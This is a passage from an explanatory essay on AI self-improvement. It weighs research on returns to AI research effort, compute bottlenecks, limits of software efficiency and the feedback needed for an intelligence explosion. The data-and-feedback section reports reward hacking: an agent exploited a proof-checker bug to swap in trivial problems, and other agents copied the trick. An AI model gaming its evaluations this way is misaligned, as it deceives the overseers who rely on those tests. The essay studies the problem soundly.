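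| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 9% shorter | 44 months |

A realistic λ therefore delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. The delay can be long because r determines only whether progress speeds up, while the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. With a smaller gap, software also has to improve much more before the pace is ten times faster. The improvement needed is about 500-fold in the first row of the table, 4,000-fold in the third and 17 million-fold in the last. It is not at all clear that software can improve that much.

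The results are also sensitive to r. With λ at 1, Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate of r, 1.2, gives 37 months, and their highest, 1.9, gives about 15 months.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much, since every figure in the last column is proportional to it. If software efficiency improves only threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29. But there is good reason to think 4.5 months is too long, because that is the pace companies achieve now, and full automation would suddenly give them a far larger research workforce. Eth and Davidson guess that this alone would cut the doubling time for efficiency to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, progress would speed up another tenfold within four months in the first row of the table and within ten months in the last.

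None of these figures should be extrapolated much further. With Chan and colleagues' values, the equation gives infinitely good software about two months after progress becomes ten times faster, a result they acknowledge is impossible. In the equation, researchers can also use each improvement immediately to work on the next, although training a model can take months.

### Reasons r could be lower

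The most serious problem with the estimates is that they credit researchers alone for improvements in AI software made while companies were also giving them much more computing power for experiments. If some of that progress depended on the extra computing power, adding researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the past record implies. Chan and colleagues point out that some discoveries are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

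Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with figures from OpenAI. From late 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed that computing matters in proportion to its share of the research budget, which they put at about two-thirds. On that assumption, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software improved threefold. That makes r about 0.96, which is very close to the threshold.

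Even this figure depends on hardware growing along with the workforce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if hardware stopped growing, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1. How far they would fall depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and economists disagree about that.

The equation may also fail when the workforce grows very fast. Economists have tested it on research efforts that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce could grow many times over within a year. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher such as Alec Radford couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell has proposed a version of the equation in which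 the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version is more plausible but harder to fit to data.

### Reasons r could be higher

The estimates cover the efficiency of the main training run but mostly ignore *post-training*, the further work that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single post-training technique often improves performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Counting these gains would raise the estimated growth of software quality and therefore r. The estimates also assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

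OpenAI's figures probably also understate r because they leave out research done elsewhere. The company uses ideas from universities and other companies, and academic researchers' resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own. Including academic resources would lower the growth rate of total research effort and raise the estimate of r.

Publication counts have a similar problem, but the error could go either way. Ho and Whitfill's measure for language models counts papers on language, yet the transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. Including all vision research would add many papers that have nothing to do with language models. Leaving out a neighbouring field biases r upwards if that field has grown faster than the measured one, and downwards if it has grown more slowly.

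### More researchers or better ones?

It is less clear which way the choice of efficiency measure biases the result. The size of the workforce depends on how efficient software is to run, but the estimates of r for AI measure how efficient it is to train. A company that can train AI more efficiently usually spends the savings on a more capable model, so it gets better researchers, but not necessarily more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

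If better researchers can do work that adding more researchers can't, the equation understates the value of gains in ability. Eth and Davidson note that new abilities have done more than lower running costs to make AI useful in recent years. But Ho and Whitfill point out that r might be lower if it measured growth in intelligence itself, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

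### How much weight can r bear?

Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence limited. Their conclusion fits the publication-based estimates, which mostly favour an r modestly above 1, but the chess data and the OpenAI figures put r slightly below 1. The known errors are larger than the gap between any of these estimates and the threshold of 1, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that r is probably not far from 1 while hardware keeps growing, and lower if it stops.

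If so, the jump in research effort at full automation may matter more than r. With a doubling time of one month and r at exactly 1, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year without accelerating. At the 4.5-month pace, it would improve a little over sixfold.

Better estimates will probably have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the budget affects what they discover. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or how much of the progress attributed to better software really comes from better data. But testing an idea at the largest scale requires enough computing power to train a leading model, which very few organisations have.

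## How far could better software alone carry AI?

Even if r is above 1, acceleration must end when software gets close to the best that is physically possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that, before then, better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

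A "year of progress" here is the amount AI improved in a typical year between 2020 and 2024, from better hardware and software combined. It corresponds to roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three such years separate GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, from the first ChatGPT, and three more separate the first ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a company with fixed hardware needs two years' worth of software improvements to make one year of progress.

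### The scenario and its inputs

The model starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person. The AIs take over all of the company's research. The company gets no more computing power, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand what the AIs have done. Four inputs then determine what happens.

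| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to adding researchers at one moment (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The *initial speed-up* is how much faster software improves as soon as the AIs take over. Surveys of AI researchers imply 10-fold, 21-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the question is asked. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold. In that calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication, so it multiplies the pace by a further 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value, 8, because weaker AIs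 would already have made many of the easy improvements by then.

They base their value of r on the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it because better software also makes AI researchers more capable, and lower it because hardware is fixed and ideas are getting harder to find.

The last input, p, is λ from the equation for r, scaled down because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, or about 1.23 at the central value of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden get this value by multiplying a λ of 0.6 by 0.5, the share of software progress they credit to researchers. They know of no good evidence for the λ of 0.6.

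### How good could software get?

Software efficiency must have a limit, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is in two steps, using the human brain as an intermediate reference point.

A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, so a person who becomes an expert over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) uses about 10^24 operations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, so the training would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They use a range of 100 to a million times less efficient because both figures are very uncertain.

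They then list the ways in which an ideal learner could do better than a person.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3- to 100-fold |
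| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3- to 10-fold |

The first row has the widest range and the most explicit reasoning. DeepMind found in 2022 that training a language model to a given standard takes the least computation when it uses about 20 tokens of text for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The brain has around 10^14 synapses, which are roughly its parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By the standards of language models, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives, probably because people don't live long enough to learn more. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with more data could match a person's performance with less than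 a ten-thousandth of the computation.

The low estimates multiply to a gain of about 10^4, and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10^10, because some of the gains may overlap and 10^14 seemed extreme. Including the gap between the first automated researchers and human learning raises the total to between 10^6 and 10^16, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at tenfold a year.

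These gains would be enormous by the standards of AI so far. Epoch AI has found that training an AI as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times more efficient in three years, and it has not found a much larger gain over any period. But such studies measure how much less computing power it takes to reproduce an old result, while the model depends on how much better an AI the same computers could train. There may be much more room for that kind of improvement, and nobody seems to have measured it.

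### Following one run

In the model, software doubles once when it improves enough to help research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. That is twice as fast as their estimate for training efficiency, because this measure also counts gains in ability. Software thus contributes four doublings a year and hardware contributes as much again, so a year of progress equals eight doublings. The central estimate puts the limit 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings.

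The simulation repeats a short loop. It doubles the software and adds the time this took to the clock. It then works out how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

While r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Finally, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the limit, and repeats the steps.

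With the central values, the eightfold initial speed-up cuts the first doubling from three months to 11 days. Each doubling lowers r by about 0.014.

| Progress since full automation | Time elapsed | r | Next doubling takes | Software pace compared with 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 1.20 | 11 days | 8 times |
| 1 year | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9 days | 10 times |
| 2 years | 5.0 months | 0.98 | 9 days | 10.7 times |
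| 3 years | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days | 9.5 times |
| 4 years | 10.3 months | 0.76 | 14 days | 6.6 times |
| 5 years | 15 months | 0.65 | 27 days | 3.4 times |
| 6 years | 26 months | 0.55 | 79 days | 1.2 times |

The pace peaks just before five months, when r falls below 1, and is then only a third higher than at the start. Most of the speed in this run therefore comes from the initial jump. AI makes about 4.4 years of progress in the first year and 1.4 in the second. In the third year, millions of AI researchers improve software about as fast as human researchers did in the early 2020s. It takes six years after full automation to make seven years of progress, even though software is still four years of progress short of its limit at that point.

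### The spread of outcomes

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as before and could be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI, because that would require effective compute to grow by a factor of 10^30.

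In the discussion after *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* was published online, the researcher Lukas Finnveden worked out where these probabilities come from. If r stayed at 1, an initial speed-up of at least sixfold would produce three years of AI progress in one year. The central estimates of r and the initial speed-up are both slightly higher than that, so three years is a little more likely than not. Ten years of progress in one year requires r to start above 1 and the limit to be more than ten years of progress away, each of which has a probability of about 60%. The probability of both is roughly a third, but progress slows well before it reaches the limit, which lowers the probability of ten years to about 20%.

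A second version of the model adds a five-year build-up, in which weaker AIs increasingly speed up research before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, mainly because Davidson and Houlden give this version a higher r and a more distant limit to reflect its less advanced starting software. Davidson says that with the original inputs, the build-up would slow the later acceleration.

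### What would six years of progress produce?

Six years of progress is a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is hard to picture. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a way to translate such increases into numbers of AIs and their abilities in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He guesses that a company could use each tenfold increase to run three times as many copies, make them 1.25 times as fast, and improve their rank among human professionals 20-fold. (Moving from the 1,000th best engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. An AI that is already the best would move ahead by an equivalent distance.)

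Davidson and Houlden apply this to a company with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed. After six years of progress, it would have 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one at a leading AI company. Together, they would do as many hours of thinking as 3.6 billion people, the number of people in the world who have jobs.

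The central run takes 26 months to get that far. After one year it has made 4.4 years of progress, which by the same conversion gives about 4 million AIs that work at 80 times human speed and are ahead of the top expert by about twice the gap. Greenblatt's own median forecast is faster, with the full million-fold gain arriving within a year of full automation.

The least certain part of the conversion is how much more capable each AI becomes. Greenblatt thinks rank among people is a reasonable guide near the top of the human range but understates progress beyond it. The best Go programs, for example, would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths. He prefers to measure progress in standard deviations, which describe how far people typically differ from the average, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4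 scored roughly one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Six tenfold increases would put AIs about six standard deviations above the best people in a field, which is more than the gap between the median professional and the best of two million.

Whether such a workforce is a superintelligence depends on the definition. It would very probably meet Genewein and colleagues' bar on problems that require only thought and computation. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 years of work. The 30 million AIs would do over 7,000 times as much in one year, and each would be more capable than the experts. Problems that require slow laboratory experiments would remain harder.

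The model also measures only how good AI is at AI research. Davidson and Houlden expect AI to be significantly superhuman in many broad fields, which still falls short of superintelligence. They roughly equate the superintelligent AI researcher in the AI 2027 scenario with six years of progress after full automation, and the scenario's superintelligence in every cognitive field with about ten. On that estimate, software alone would have only about a 20% chance of producing full superintelligence within a year. In the central run, it would not do so within a human lifetime, so the company would need more hardware.

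### How much do the guesses matter?

One participant in the online discussion objected that the model was more formal than the evidence for its inputs justified. For example, the paper allows at most a 300-fold gain from better teaching material but gives no reason why the gain couldn't be 3,000-fold or three million-fold. The participant also pointed out that half the estimates of the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that readers would mistake a Monte Carlo simulation for evidence.

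Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, so anyone can see how each guess affects the result and substitute their own. He had estimated the limits by asking people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be. He conceded that these numbers were especially speculative and that he had probably understated the uncertainty, and he added warnings to the paper. The original version had already called the model "extremely basic" and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers.

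The objection is right about the limits of software, but those limits matter less than one might expect. The table shows AI progress in the first year when one input is set to its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Progress at the lowest value | Progress at the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.0 years | 11 years (the limit) |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
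| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Returns to adding researchers (p) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The most important input is r, followed by the initial speed-up. The limits matter mainly for the most extreme outcomes, because AI gets near them only if r is high. Davidson checked this by raising the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. This raised the chance of making ten years of progress in one year by about ten percentage points, but barely changed the chance of making three years of progress in one year.

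The evidence on r is therefore the main reason to doubt the headline result. The central value of 1.2 is meant to apply with fixed hardware, yet Ho and Whitfill calculated that holding hardware fixed could push all their estimates below 1. The central run produces about three years of progress in the first year if r starts at 1, and 1.5 years if r starts at 0.6. Even 1.5 years is three times what software contributed in a typical recent year, because most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up.

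Several other assumptions could make the central run too fast. Davidson doubts that r would stay above 1 for as long as the model allows, since returns might fall sharply long before software approached its limits. He may also have overestimated the value of more capable researchers. His inputs imply that a tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training makes research four times as fast, but when he checked this against a survey of AI company staff and Greenblatt's conversion, he got only 2.2 times. He also agreed with a reader that the model neglects data. Much recent progress came from training on text that people had already put on the internet. AI researchers won't find another source like it, so they would have to create their own training material, although material designed to teach particular skills might be much better than ordinary web pages.

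Other errors make the model underestimate progress. A company would probably keep adding chips, which Davidson estimates would contribute another six months to a year of progress each year. The model, like the equation behind r, may also undervalue ability, because a mind more capable than any human's might find easy discoveries that people had missed.

The model's treatment of experiments is harder to defend. It assumes that adding researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power, no matter how many researchers there already are. By the end of the central run's first year, the company has the equivalent of tens of billions of times its original number of AI researchers, all sharing the computers it started with.

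## Could scarce computing power or stubborn tasks stop the acceleration?

AI researchers find out what works mostly by training models and testing them, which takes computing power. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and each discovery takes one experiment and one month of a researcher's work. The company makes 100 discoveries a month. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 but the company gets no more chips, it still makes 100 discoveries a month, because it can still run only 100 experiments. If later discoveries take two experiments each, the company makes only 50 a month, however many researchers it adds.

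Real research is more flexible than this. Extra researchers can design better experiments, choose more carefully which ones to run and stop the unpromising ones early. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for combining two inputs is:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

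Here K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace then approaches a ceiling that only more computing power can raise. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. The table shows what happens when labour grows 1,000-fold, computing power stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

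| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the example above) | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation in effect sets σ at 1. That choice matters little at first but much more as labour grows. With ten billion times the original labour, the formula gives a pace 100,000 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 30 times as fast if σ is 0.83. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.83, it falls from 32 to about 8 if computing power has a weight of two-thirds, its share of research budgets in Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

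### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the equation behind r, the returns to research effort, to work out under what conditions software could keep accelerating without more hardware.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight on labour is above 1 |
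| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If labour has a weight of one-third, the middle row requires an r above 3, which is higher than nearly all the estimates. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, they compiled 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more computing power per employee, while one that can't will keep the ratio about the same.

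Computing became far cheaper over the decade, and the companies' use of it per employee grew faster than its price fell. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers could easily make up for scarce computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can afford to run near the size of its leading models. As the best models grow, experiments may have to grow with them to reveal anything useful about them. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the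 example with 100 researchers.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

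The assumption creates another problem for the second version. Whitfill and Wu use the size of training runs to help explain research computing per employee, but they calculated research computing from the size of training runs. This is partly why the model fits the data so closely, and it leaves little variation for prices to explain.

The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They also point out that if the first estimate were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

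### Do experiments have to keep growing?

If experiments can stay the same size, better software alone relieves the shortage of computing power. If researchers halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Since both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and only r determines whether progress accelerates. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this undermines the objection, which assumed one input was fixed.

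The benefit disappears if experiments have to grow in proportion to the best models. The company would use the same efficiency gain to train a better leading model, and an experiment a tenth of that model's size would still take a tenth of its computing power. The company could therefore run no more of these experiments than before, unless its researchers got better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

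There is some evidence that AI software can keep improving with fewer large experiments. Davidson notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of those experiments strictly limited software progress, progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

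But small experiments can miss much of an idea's benefit. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Without the innovations whose benefits depend on scale, the gain was about 2.6-fold. Small tests of the most valuable ideas would therefore have shown much less of their benefit.

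Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies that expected to keep adding chips had little reason to develop methods that work best in small training runs. Academic laboratories with small budgets already develop such methods to some extent, and AIs working with fixed hardware would have good reason to do the same, though nobody knows how much they would find.

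Davidson also thinks that some ways of improving AI don't need large experiments. AIs could write better software for a model to use, or generate training data from their own work. The acceleration could continue if just one of these methods improved AI enough. This is possible, but he gives no measurement of how much any of them could improve it.

Davidson makes a stronger case against borrowing estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI had cited a value of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed. Such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an automated research workforce could grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that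 making every researcher at a company as good as its best one would speed up progress sixfold. σ also tends to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. Factories take years to reorganise, but he thinks fast AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks.

His own best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds it implausible that progress would be capped below ten times its current pace even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. He accepts that a sceptic could disagree. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson and Houlden's central run, which has no ceiling, reaches about 25,000-fold in that time.

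### Tasks that AI can't do

Even unlimited experiments wouldn't sustain an acceleration if research depended on work that only people could do. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that the equation behind r combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats it as equivalent to doing the task with less computing power.

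The model holds the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI fixed, so only better software can increase research output. σ describes how well more work on one research task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The table shows total research output compared with what the human staff could produce alone.

| AI researchers per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
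|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 times | 11 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 68 times | 101 times |
| 10,000 | 5.9 times | 315 times | 7,800 times |

Greater efficiency adds little while people still have to do half of the tasks. But if efficiency stays at ten AI researchers per person, teaching AI to do more tasks stops helping at an 11-fold gain, because the company has the equivalent of only 11 researchers for every person it employs, and new abilities just spread the same amount of work over more tasks.

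Acceleration can therefore continue only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each, and both values must be above 1. The efficiency return counts doublings of efficiency, and the capability return counts doublings of the ceiling set by human-only tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. This figure combines four estimates, with half the weight on the 3.2-fold annual gain in the efficiency of running AI and the rest on three estimates based on training. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a return of 1.07.

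No public record shows what share of AI research tasks has been automated, so Tadepalli infers it from AI's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Together, these figures give a capability return of 3.45.

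| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges simply span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which is the more reliable result.

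The capability return depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, and there is little data on those. Only 15 of the tasks with measured completion times took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. If long research projects contain a lot of work that AI can't do, the estimated return is too high. But even Tadepalli's lowest value for the distribution of task lengths would reduce the return to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

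The efficiency return can fall very little before the acceleration stops. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The four efficiency estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Using only the 3.2-fold figure for running AI would raise the return to about 1.4, while using only the training gains that don't depend on scale would cut it to about 0.1.

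The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting it as a research input that grew along with staff would lower the efficiency return to 0.8. But progress could also be faster than in the model, where people always keep some share of the tasks and AI never fully automates research. The model also counts an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person only as greater efficiency at a task people can already do, although this ability might be worth far more.

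### Data and feedback

AI researchers also need training material for their systems and a way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues list both among the possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence.

Models are growing faster than the supply of new human-written text, and by one estimate developers will run out of it within this decade. AI can write unlimited text, but training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop them improving or even make them worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a more promising method, which resembles how AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go. A model uses extra computing power to search for better answers than it would normally give, and developers train the next model on those answers. Simulated environments can also generate more data as computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues expect a shortage of data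 to slow progress rather than stop it, though both remedies use computing power that experiments also need.

Researchers disagree about how much software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most of it does, and another that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data. They think filtering web text was probably a one-time gain, but that AIs could plausibly automate producing specialised training material.

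Feedback is harder to scale. To improve a system, developers need tests that distinguish better versions from worse ones, and new tests already become too easy for AI quickly. Once AI is better than people at most research, human experts can't reliably judge its work, or can't do so fast enough. If developers use an automated test instead, a system under strong pressure to raise its score may exploit a flaw in the test before it finds a real improvement.

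Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the experiment think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in a human.

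Developers could use AI to create new tests, but nobody knows how to build an automated test of *general* ability beyond the human level. They could also judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific discoveries, but discoveries are too rare to give frequent feedback. Genewein and colleagues consider the problem of evaluation unsolved. It is probably a more serious obstacle than a shortage of data, because extra computing power can produce more training material but can't by itself show that the material is good.

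### How an acceleration could fizzle out

Good feedback is much easier to get for some kinds of AI research than for others. Researchers can easily measure whether a program runs faster, but the value of a new model design may be unclear until someone trains a large model with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up some parts of the research much more than others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt.

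Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole run about 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that part can more than double the efficiency of the whole run. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already achieves half of their potential speed, AI can at most double that speed.

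Cunningham and colleagues at METR found a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but spending beyond a few thousand dollars on a run achieved little more. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general, but they fit the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements.

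Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate that r is about 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point, for efficiency to double again as quickly.

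The actual productivity gain per point has been about 9% at most. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the effect of each point is growing, so it could cross the threshold soon.

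The threshold is uncertain for the same reason as Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold. At that rate, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them above all to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

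Randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill suggest would be expensive, though using AI systems instead of human researchers would make them cheaper. The cheapest way to learn whether researchers can substitute for computing power is to ask research managers in a survey how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

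## How short can each round of improvement become?

Even with plenty of computing power and no tasks left that only people can do, AI research takes time. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a system, test it and put the system to work before that system can start looking for the next improvement. The length of one round is called the *generation time*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that AI progress can run away to infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

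The growth equation behind r leaves out generation time and treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. With Chan and colleagues' values, the equation therefore predicts infinitely good software less than two years after full automation. Mathematicians call such a point, by which a quantity has passed every finite level, a *singularity*. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers use these equations because they may accurately describe much of the growth before they break down.

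### Infinity takes infinitely many rounds

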